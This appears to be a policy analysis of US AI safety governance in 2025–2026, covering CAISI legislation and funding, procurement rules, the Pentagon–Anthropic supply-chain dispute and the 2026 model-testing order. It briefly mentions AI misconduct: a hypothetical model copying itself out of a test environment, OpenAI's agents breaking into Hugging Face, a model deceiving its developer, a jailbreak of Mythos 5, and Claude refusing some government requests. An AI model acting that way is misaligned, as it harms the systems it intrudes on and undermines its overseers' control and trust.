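CAISI also has a $10 million loan from a federal fund for modernising technology, spread over two years, so Transformer put its resources for 2026 at about $15 million. The British institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. CAISI had only about 30 employees when Trump took office.

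Six times $15 million is $90 million, near the figure Obernolte gave a House hearing in July, when he said CAISI would need "closer to $100 million a year". H.R. 9363 would authorise a fifth of that. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Transformer that the increase would let CAISI do roughly what it does now, a little better.

At the committee's June session, Obernolte himself had called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but he withdrew the amendment, saying nobody could yet know the right amount (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*). He also withdrew a proposal to lift the limit of 15 specially paid experts. People familiar with the talks gave Transformer another reason for stopping at $20 million. They said a House rule bars bills from authorising more than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, and that the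 ceiling for CAISI was $20 million.

Nobody prominent argued that CAISI had enough money. Brian Babin, the Texas Republican who chairs the committee, supported a larger sum, and Zoe Lofgren, its senior Democrat, said she would have voted for the $100 million. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, agreed in July that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", because the experts it needs can easily earn more at private companies.

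But the House spending bill for fiscal 2027 gives NIST's research programmes $725 million, a cut of $119 million, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats. To reach $100 million, CAISI would need a tenfold increase in its yearly appropriation while NIST, its parent agency, was losing funding. If Congress authorised $100 million but kept appropriating "up to" $10 million, advocates would have their statute, but the institute would stay as small as it is now.

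### What a statute would have prevented

By the summer of 2026 the administration had interfered with CAISI several times without trying to close it. Transformer describes most of these episodes. They provide a rough test of how much H.R. 9363 would have protected CAISI if it had already been law.

| What happened | Would H.R. 9363 have stopped it? |
|---|---|
| In June 2025 Lutnick changed the institute's tasks in a press release | Partly. He could not have dropped a listed duty, but he could have set priorities among them |
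| In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became CAISI's head | No. The director would have no fixed term and no protection from dismissal |
| In May 2026 the Commerce Department took down a web page about its testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft | No. The bill does not require officials to disclose agreements |
| In June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models | Probably not. The director "may" publish them, and the secretary chooses the director |
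| Presidential advisers restricted access to two Anthropic models, with CAISI only on the edge of the decision | Partly. The White House would have to include the director in any interagency process on AI policy, but not take the advice |

The bill would protect CAISI best against abolition. To close it, a secretary would need Congress to repeal the law, or would have to neglect it so badly that Congress noticed from the yearly report on its budget and goals. Transformer argues that this security would also help CAISI recruit, which is plausible because few people leave a well-paid job for an office that the next secretary could close.

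The protection would lapse, though. If Congress passed H.R. 9363 in early 2027, the law would expire in early 2032, so it would cover the change of president in January 2029 but not a change in January 2033. The center in the Senate bill has no end date, which is probably its biggest advantage for an advocate whose main fear is another reversal like the one in January 2025.

Burns's removal showed that the administration could change how CAISI worked by choosing who ran it, without altering its tasks or budget. Congress could make that more difficult by requiring the Senate to confirm the director, or by giving the director a fixed term and requiring a reason for dismissal. Neither bill does so. Presidents of both parties usually resist such limits, and courts have become less willing to uphold them, so adding one might have kept the bill from passing through committee so easily.

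Moving CAISI out of the Commerce Department might help a little, although its new department would still answer to the same president. Some legislators have discussed placing it in the Energy, State or Defense Department, because the Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth and may be reluctant to hold back a profitable model. H.R. 9363 allows, but does not require, the commerce secretary to study moving CAISI within the Commerce Department.

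### Voluntary testing and the price of a statute

Neither bill requires a company to submit a model, fix a flaw that testers find, or delay a release. Transformer's main complaint about CAISI is that nobody in the government or at the AI companies has to listen to it, and writing the existing arrangement into law would not change that. Biden's reporting duty was narrower, but companies had to comply with it.

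H.R. 9363 would also bar federal and state bodies from using information that a company gave CAISI to regulate the company's related activities, and it would bar CAISI from publishing the information without the company's consent. The reason is sensible, since a company that expects its disclosures to lead to penalties will disclose very little. But if a developer told CAISI that one of its models had copied itself out of a test environment, the officials with power to act might have to discover the same facts some other way.

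Advocates who support the bill can answer that voluntary testing is far better than none. The companies' published reports on GPT-5.6 and on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several flaws that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. Like CAISI, the British institute has no direct regulatory powers, but it has more money and closer ties to the rest of its government. The comparison therefore suggests that resources and influence matter at least as much as legal compulsion, though it doesn't show what would happen if a developer refused to cooperate.

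A statute for CAISI could also be used to win support for a deal that advocates dislike. The original draft combined it with preemption, and according to Transformer, the preemption clause left that draft almost no chance of passing in the current Congress. Splitting the draft separated the CAISI bill from the dispute over preemption, though perhaps only temporarily. In September Obernolte told a conference that the pieces could be recombined into one bill for a floor vote in December, Saxena reported. By then none of the Science Committee's bills had reached the floor.

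That delay is some evidence against Leicht's view that Congress quietly passes measures that burden nobody. H.R. 9363 imposes no duty on any company and had support from both parties, but it was still pending nearly three months after a unanimous committee vote. House leaders may have given it a low priority. They may also have held it back because a popular bill could help win votes for a larger package, though there is no direct evidence that they did.

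Some advocates would worry more if the bill passed. Once Congress has created a testing body with no "regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority", members can tell voters that they have dealt with AI safety, and companies can cite the law as a settled decision. This danger is greater with the Senate bill, which gives the center a weaker mission and no end date. The House bill sets an end date, which would force Congress to reconsider after several years of reports on what CAISI could not do.

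Some members of the next Congress have more ambitious plans. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has proposed that NIST lead a process to test and verify AI models, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Abdul El-Sayed, the senator-elect from Michigan, wants an independent AI safety agency. An established CAISI could supply the staff and methods for either plan, but opponents could also cite it to argue that neither is necessary.

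Unless Congress passes them first, both CAISI bills will expire in early January 2027 and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The House will then have a Democratic majority, which should help Lofgren's case for a larger budget. George Whitesides, the California Democrat who wrote the amendment on autonomous AI research, will also have some support from the cross-party AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which he helped launch in November. Lau and colleagues reported that the caucus had already attracted more than two dozen House members.

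## Procurement and national-security law as anchors, 2025 to 2026

While the bills on CAISI and frontier developers waited in Congress, some advocates saw openings in the government's existing purchases of AI and in the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence policy bill Congress passes every year. An agency can write safety terms into a contract without any new law. A measure presented as national security can win votes from both parties and be added to the defence bill, which party leaders treat as one that has to pass.

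A federal agency buying a model can require the developer's test results as a condition of sale, whereas Biden needed the Defense Production Act to make developers report them. Advocates also hoped that companies would extend the government's terms to other customers, since maintaining two versions of a product is expensive. That looks doubtful for frontier models, because Anthropic built a separate version of Claude, Claude Gov, for national-security customers. A clause in a federal contract may therefore not affect other customers.

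### What Trump's purchasing rules kept

The budget office's two memoranda of April 2025, M-25-21 on using AI and M-25-22 on buying it, kept more of Biden's rules than the repeal of his order would suggest. Agencies still needed AI governance boards and still had to publish inventories of their AI systems, as Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* pointed out. The memoranda merged Biden's categories of "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI into one, "high-impact" AI, which covers systems whose output significantly affects matters such as civil rights, access to government services, health or critical infrastructure.

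An agency that deploys such a system must test it beforehand, assess its likely effects and monitor it afterwards. It must also train the staff who oversee it, give people a timely human review of decisions, and collect feedback from users and the public (Covington's *OMB Issues First Trump 2.0-Era Requirements* (2025)). M-25-22 applies these practices to contracts. According to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*, a contract must let the agency regularly evaluate the system's performance and risks.

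AI safety advocates can take little credit for this. Friedler and Selbst (2026), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, trace both presidents' memoranda to a decade of work by civil-society groups, companies and academics that led to Biden's "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights". The Blueprint was mostly about discrimination, privacy and faulty automated decisions. Its ideas survived two rule changes, probably because agencies had already built offices and procedures around them.

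The memoranda are also weaker than they look because they exempt national-security systems and let an agency's chief AI officer waive the minimum practices for a particular use. Because they instruct agencies, not companies, the government would have to change its general purchasing regulation to bind every contractor to AI-specific terms, as JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* explains. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology told FedScoop that the core safeguards survived "on paper" but that it remained to be seen how faithfully agencies would apply them.

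### New terms, from "woke AI" to "any lawful use"

On 23 July 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. The order contrasts neutrality with favouring "dogmas" such as diversity, equity and inclusion. A supplier that breaks these principles and does not fix the problem can lose its contract and have to pay for removing the model.

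In December 2025 the budget office explained how to apply the order in memorandum M-26-04. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to change their purchasing policies. They had to ask suppliers for an acceptable-use policy, documents describing the model, and a way to report outputs that break the principles. Some of this paperwork overlaps with what safety advocates want published, but agencies collect it to check for political bias, and the order does not require tests for dangerous capabilities.

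The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, went further in 2026. On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed it to put an "any lawful use" provision into every contract for AI services, which stops suppliers from forbidding any legal use. This part of his memorandum was headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". In March the General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, proposed a similar licence term for its own contracts.

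Advocates had hoped the government would use procurement to demand more safety than the law required. Through the clause, Hegseth instead demanded that suppliers ask for no more than the law required.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Defense Department had used Claude Gov since March 2025 under a policy that allowed foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could neither see how the department used the model nor stop it, so these limits were purely contractual, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025, with the limits in place, the department gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

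That autumn the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible. He offered to help the department move to another supplier if it disagreed.

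On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei and gave him three days to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that shuts a company out of defence work. Alternatively, he might declare Anthropic essential under the Defense Production Act and compel it to supply Claude without limits. Republicans had objected when Biden used the same act only to ask AI companies for information.

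After Anthropic refused, Trump told every federal agency on 27 February to stop using its technology, and about an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Anthropic received formal notices under two statutes on 4 March. The same morning, Emil Michael, the under secretary whose four-page memorandum justified the designation, emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing a contract.

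#### Two courts, two statutes

Anthropic sued in San Francisco and Washington on 9 March. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures later that month while the case went on, but the appeals court in Washington declined to do the same in April. MeriTalk reported that the company was excluded from Defense Department contracts for the time being but could still work with other agencies. The two courts also disagreed in their final rulings.

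| | San Francisco: Judge Lin | Washington: D.C. Circuit appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 act on supply-chain security |
| What counts as a risk | An adversary who may sabotage or subvert a national-security system | "Any person" who may deny, disrupt or manipulate the technology |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by 2 votes to 1, 25 September 2026 |
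| Was it retaliation for speech? | Yes, for criticising the administration's views | No, it followed from refusing the contract terms |
| Procedural failures | Denied Anthropic due process | Harmless, because a proper process would not have changed the decision |
| Position afterwards | Struck down the designation and the wider ban; Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) expected an appeal | The department may remove Claude and bar contractors from using it in defence work |

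Lin's ruling left the second designation in place. Michael could therefore say after the ruling that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*).

The judges disagreed partly because the statutes differ and partly because they concentrated on different facts. Lin emphasised that Anthropic cannot access a model once the department has installed it. The government had first claimed that the company might switch Claude off during an operation, then argued instead that it might supply a "poisoned" update. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in Washington, emphasised that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude before delivery. He thought the department could reasonably fear that future versions would refuse work the department considered necessary. He wrote that the law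 depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that her colleagues had stretched the word "manipulate", according to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a commentary that mostly favours the Pentagon. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, claiming that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that could reach any contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). On 18 November the administration opposed the request (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before.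 Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant a rehearing, because it had overturned three major rulings in the executive's favour since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by late November.

#### Refusing to buy and punishing the seller

The Pentagon's side has a reasonable argument about reliability. A commander who depends on software needs to know that it will do a lawful task when told to, and Claude had refused some government requests. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but should not reserve control over lawful military uses of a product the military depends on.

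That is a good reason to buy from somebody else, and Lin accepted that the department was free to do so. Hours after the Pentagon cut ties with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own deal with the department. The designation went beyond choosing a supplier because it threatened Anthropic's sales to other companies. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue, at least ten times the maximum value of the disputed contract. A government that can do this has far more power to penalise companies for safety limits than to reward them through its purchases.

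If the ruling in Washington stands, other suppliers will have to consider it too, because every frontier developer trains its models to refuse some requests. Under Katsas's reading, a department that wanted a model to carry out one of those requests could treat the refusal as a supply-chain risk, even if the company's motives were good. A cautious supplier might respond by giving the government a model with fewer safeguards, or by keeping quiet about its doubts over military uses.

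Anthropic found allies well outside the safety movement. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists supporting briefs from retired military officers, the American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato Institute, a group of Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google. The trade groups TechNet and CCIA also supported Anthropic. Most of these allies were presumably defending contractors' rights or free speech, so their support is weak evidence of whether they would back safety terms in contracts.

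### The yearly defence act

Congress can put terms into defence contracts itself, and then a later secretary cannot drop them by memorandum. It did some of this in the defence act for fiscal 2026, which Trump signed on 18 December 2025. Its AI provisions include:

- **Section 1513:** the department must write security standards for the AI it buys, covering insiders, tampering, poisoned training data and theft, and then put them into its contracts.
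- **Section 1532:** the department must remove AI made by the Chinese company DeepSeek, and its contractors may not use it in defence work.
- **Section 1533:** a team from across the department must develop a common way of assessing AI models.
- **Section 1535:** a senior committee must study AI systems more advanced than any that exist, including artificial general intelligence, and propose how the department should govern them.

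Sections 1513 and 1535 come closest to what safety advocates had been asking for. By early 2025 some were urging the government to secure data centres against theft of model weights. Section 1513 protects models from outsiders, though it doesn't limit what a model may do. In section 1535 Congress told a department for the first time to plan for AI beyond the current frontier, but the section produces only advice.

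The best evidence for the national-security route is Biden's August 2023 executive order restricting American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing, which had little to do with AI safety. Trump kept the programme, and Congress wrote a version of it into the fiscal 2026 National Defense Authorization Act. Unlike the reporting duty in Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, the investment restrictions were aimed at China, and most members of both parties already wanted them.

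Congress had not passed the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027 by the start of December 2026. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each approved a version by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). After the midterm elections, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the bill's future uncertain because the parties disagreed about total spending and military action against Iran. A separate Senate proposal would require the Pentagon's large AI suppliers to report incidents. An annual bill gives advocates and their opponents a new chance every year, but an unrelated dispute can delay both sides' provisions.

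Safety groups and China hawks agree most about chip export controls, the main AI proposal for the 2027 defence act. Hawks want to keep advanced chips from China's military, while safety groups want fewer developers competing to build the most advanced AI and a supply of computing power that governments can track. Both had backed the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China, but negotiators left it out of the 2026 defence act. That same month, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped, Lau and colleagues report. In November members of both parties circulated text for the 2027 act drawn from several bills, including one that would permanently ban sales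 of the most advanced chips to China. Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries both supported adding restrictions. Agreement between the parties evidently did not stop the president from approving the sales on his own authority, but a statute would bind him.

### Security in the AI Action Plan

Several of the advocates' requests also appeared in Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan largely repeated Lutnick's instructions to CAISI on testing models. Under the plan, DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, would lead a research programme on interpretability (how models reach their answers), methods of controlling AI systems, and resistance to attack. The plan also proposed high-security data centres for military and intelligence work, and a centre where operators of critical infrastructure could share warnings about AI-related threats.

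The biosecurity items were more specific. Companies that synthesise DNA to order could unknowingly supply someone who is building a pathogen, perhaps with an AI model's help. Biden's 2023 order had started to make screening of orders a condition of federal research funding. Trump's plan kept the condition, added checks on customers, and called for the government to enforce the rule instead of taking institutions' word that they complied. It also proposed that synthesis companies share information about suspicious customers, so that someone refused by one company could not simply try another.

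Safety advocates could welcome nearly all of this. Much of it had been in Biden's policy, which Trump revoked, and it returned because it dealt with weapons and foreign rivals. But the plan is a list of recommendations from the White House to its own agencies. It has less legal force than the 2023 order, and the next president can ignore it without revoking anything.

### Votes, money and secrecy

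Security arguments have won votes that other arguments did not. They led to the AI provisions in the 2026 defence act and gave Lutnick a reason to keep the testing institute. Trump's return to model testing in the June 2026 order built on work that his officials already regarded as national security. Leicht had warned that a new name would fail without a new agenda, and these successes mostly support his view, since they involve weapons, theft and China.

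Funding has followed too, but mostly for building AI. The administration asked Congress for $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure in fiscal 2027, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. That is 4,600 times CAISI's yearly appropriation. The department may get much less, because the request depended on a party-line budget bill that Congress had not passed by the elections, but even a small part of it would far exceed what the government spends on testing models.

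The full title of Trump's plan begins *Winning the Race*, and officials who see AI as a race can use national security to argue against any precaution that takes time. An advocate who has spent a year telling senators that America must stay ahead of China will find it awkward to ask an American company to wait. Export controls avoid some of this difficulty because they slow China, but they might also convince Chinese leaders that they need to hurry.

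Secrecy is a more immediate problem. Officials can classify test results, and agencies don't have to include national-security systems in the AI inventories they publish. Judges also defer to the executive on security. In April, when the court in Washington refused to suspend Anthropic's designation, it weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the needs of a department at war. A public rule that a company can challenge in court works badly when the government's reasons are secret or judges are reluctant to question them.

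Harms without an attacker get less attention under a national-security framing. The Action Plan told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guide to AI risk, and the defence act does not help people who are denied a benefit by a faulty system. Loss of control also fits the framing poorly. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, no foreign government had sent them and nobody had stolen the model, so neither a ban on DeepSeek nor better data-centre security would have prevented the break-in.

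## The White House returns to model testing, May to October 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could exploit flaws in major operating systems and applications without human help. The company shared it with about 50 organisations so they could find and patch weaknesses in their own software. Automated hacking was one of the dangers Biden had listed in his 2023 order, and Trump's officials now had an actual model to worry about. When Anthropic proposed giving access to another 70 organisations, the White House objected, citing national security and doubting that the company had enough computing power to serve both them and the government.

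On 4 May, Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that officials were considering making the Pentagon test AI models used by federal, state and local governments. The next day, the Commerce Department announced agreements for CAISI, its testing institute, to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for a White House that had put speed ahead of guardrails. It was a smaller change for CAISI, because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had told it a year earlier to seek such agreements.

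### The cancelled signing

On 20 May the White House invited the leaders of five AI companies to watch Trump sign an order on AI and cybersecurity the following afternoon. It called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington. David Sacks, who had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser earlier that year, had phoned the president that morning, "unbeknownst to anybody", one official said. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Sacks told Trump some in the industry feared a voluntary review might turn into a licensing system, slow American companies and let China take the lead. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order.

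According to a leaked draft, the order required little of companies. Most of it directed agencies to strengthen their own computer systems. Developers could choose to show the government their most capable models during a 90-day review window before release.

Frazier and Rozenshtein, who both teach law, supported the draft but acknowledged its drawbacks. A company that took part would release its model later than a rival that refused. CAISI might not have enough staff to keep up with new models, since Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute had counted six releases in one recent three-month period. Officials who helped choose the early users could also favour some companies. Frazier and Rozenshtein thought these drawbacks were acceptable because frontier models pose serious cybersecurity threats. They also argued that dropping the order would not keep the government out of the industry, because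 without an agreed process officials would get access through back channels, on terms that changed from case to case.

Trump signed the order privately on 2 June. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a law firm's summary, reports that the final version cut the window from 90 days to 30. A comment in BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, called the final version practically the same document and concluded that Sacks had won only a delay. That understates his gain, because 60 days is a long time to companies that release models every few months, but the order kept the voluntary review he had objected to.

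### How section 3 works

The White House order is number 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Its section 3 gave three agencies 60 days to set up the five-step review: the Treasury; the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers signals intelligence; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which defends civilian networks.

1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark, a secret way of measuring how capable a model is at advanced cyber tasks.
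2. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides at what level a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building reaches that level.
4. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive the model.
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The aim is to help the operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and utilities, to fix weaknesses early.

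The 30 days count back from the release to partners, which comes before the public release. A company that planned to give its partners a model on 1 October could give officials access from 1 September, and the public would wait until the partners had finished. The order sets no limit on how long partners can have the model before the public release, so the whole delay could be much longer than a month.

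Section 3 ends by saying that nothing in it authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This clause does not affect officials' powers under other laws. The order also contains the usual statement that it creates no rights anyone can enforce in court, so a company could not sue to hold the government to the 30-day limit.

The order gives the Commerce Department, where the government had based its model testing since 2023, only a consulting role through NIST, CAISI's parent agency. It does not mention CAISI. Later in June, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they put the order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Gizmodo described a fight inside the White House over who should review models and how much the public should see.

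### Eighteen days of export controls

At 5.21 pm on 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, Anthropic received a government directive barring all foreign nationals from Fable 5, which was on public release, and Mythos 5, a more capable version. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. To be sure of complying, the company switched both models off for every customer. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the directive gave no specific details of the security concern.

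The White House was apparently concerned about a jailbreak, a method of getting around a model's safeguards. Amazon had reportedly described one to the administration, which worried that China might use it to reach Mythos 5, according to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026). Anthropic considered the problem narrow. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

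Lutnick ended the controls on 30 June. He wrote to Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, as Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that Anthropic had agreed to security commitments. Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July.

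Meanwhile, without any formal order, OpenAI limited its 26 June release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, whose participation it had disclosed to the government. It said the government had requested this, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

### The unpublished framework

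On 3 August the White House said it had completed the voluntary framework on time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Many people expected to read the framework, because the order classifies the benchmark but not the framework itself. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

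Officials went through the framework with companies the next day, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would learn the details. As of 10 September, the White House had still not released the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in a Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions*, which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question could matter a lot to the public because CAISI was no longer publishing its assessments. If the framework kept British testers from accessing new models, outsiders would lose one of their few sources of independent government findings.

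In October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). A September order had required agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) reported. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

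By November the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). The center had no permanent director. *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press story in La Nación, reports that some critics feared officials would soften the center's findings to please the industry, while other people thought being closer to Trump might bring it more money and prominence.

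On 3 December, officials met six AI companies and set dates for hiring outside auditors and adopting internal controls, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported. The dates apply to a separate voluntary accord the companies had signed in September.

### Licensing in practice?

Adam Conner had made his fullest case against the new system in August, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. He argued that the administration now decides what standards frontier models must meet, who gets them early and when companies may release them, without explicit authority from Congress. As an example of possible abuse, he imagined officials secretly accepting the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and rejecting the Democratic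 National Committee.

The charge also came from outside the left. On 26 June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the order a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" and cited the treatment of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as proof.

This is a fair description of June and early July. The government had just forced a competitor's best models offline, so OpenAI had good reason to treat a request as an instruction. In some ways the companies were worse off than under a formal licensing system, which would normally include published standards and a way to appeal.

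There is much less evidence for the period after August. Both interventions came before officials had finished the framework, so they reveal little about how it works. Conner also called the export controls a stark contradiction of the order's no-licensing clause. They contradicted its spirit, but the clause does not restrict the separate power the Commerce Department was using. Just Security, a site on law and national security, argued that courts would quickly stop any permit system that no statute plausibly authorized. The government could answer that export-control law authorizes one, and a company would have to sue to find out whether it does.

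Conner accepted that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He wanted Congress to give the government a temporary power to restrict such models, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override.

Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned in May that cancelling the order would leave AI companies subject to case-by-case decisions. Trump signed the order a week after their article, but case-by-case decisions continued for at least another month.

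### The 2023 and 2026 systems compared

| | 2023 order | June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10^26 operations in training, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | A level of cyber capability on a classified benchmark, set by the director of the NSA |
| Duty | Companies had to report training plans, security measures and the results of safety tests | None; companies may offer access for up to 30 days |
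| Legal basis | Section 705 of the Defense Production Act | No specific statute; the companies' consent |
| Tester | Companies tested and reported to the Commerce Department; the AI Safety Institute tested some models by agreement | Federal agencies, with the Treasury, NSA and cybersecurity agency in charge of the process |
| Publicity | Thresholds and draft reporting rule published | Order published; benchmark and threshold classified; framework withheld |

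The 2026 system is better than Biden's reporting duty in one respect that safety advocates care about, because officials can examine the model itself before release instead of reading a company's account of its own tests. Under Biden, officials could examine models before release only through the institute's separate agreements.

The 2026 order's definition is much narrower than the one in Biden's 2023 order. It excludes a model that gives expert help with a pathogen but is mediocre at hacking, and one that deceives its developer but has no unusual cyber skill. Biden's definition covered both dangers. A company could also work out from the 2023 order, before it began training, whether it would have to report, while under the 2026 order it has to ask.

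Republicans had attacked Biden for using an emergency statute to demand information. Trump avoided that objection by making the review voluntary. Ten days later, his Commerce Department used export controls to take two models off the market. Officials could not have done this under Biden's reporting requirement.

The return to testing partly confirms Anton Leicht's prediction from December 2024. He had expected politicians to turn to the institutes once the dangers became more concrete, and Mythos probably did more to change minds in the White House than two years of advocacy. But Trump put the NSA and the Treasury in charge and gave the existing institute only a minor role. The House bill to codify CAISI might have made the institute harder to bypass.

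The new testing is no safer from the next president than Biden's reporting duty was. A successor could revoke the June order in a single line, as Trump revoked Biden's, and companies could stop offering access. Officials could also keep the order but rewrite the framework without anyone outside the process noticing. Advocates who want the arrangement to last would normally ask Congress to put it into law, but in August several senators were still writing to the administration to ask what the framework was.

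## Company promises compared with executive action, 2023 to 2026

Fifteen companies made the oldest promises on frontier AI to the White House in 2023, and Apple joined in 2024. Trump's revocation of Biden's 2023 executive order did not cancel these promises, and they remain in place almost two years later. But a company can leave a promise on its website and ignore it, or replace it with a weaker one under the same name. A promise has fully lasted only if it is still published, its content is unchanged, and the company keeps it.

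### The White House commitments

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the voluntary commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, followed in September. When Apple signed, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) called the commitments "cornerstones of responsible AI innovation". That page is now archived under a notice that it is "frozen in time".

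The companies made eight commitments. They promised to test their models for dangerous capabilities, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights, and reward outsiders who found vulnerabilities. They also promised to help people recognise AI-generated audio and images, report what their models could and could not do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

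The July promises covered models more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4. The September version covered any model more powerful than the signatory's own best one, so it also applied to companies behind the leaders.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on whether companies kept these promises. It breaks the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores all 16 companies on each. For example, it divides the commitment to protect model weights into three indicators: whether the company had cybersecurity practices for its weights, had a programme to detect insider threats, and limited access to staff who needed it.

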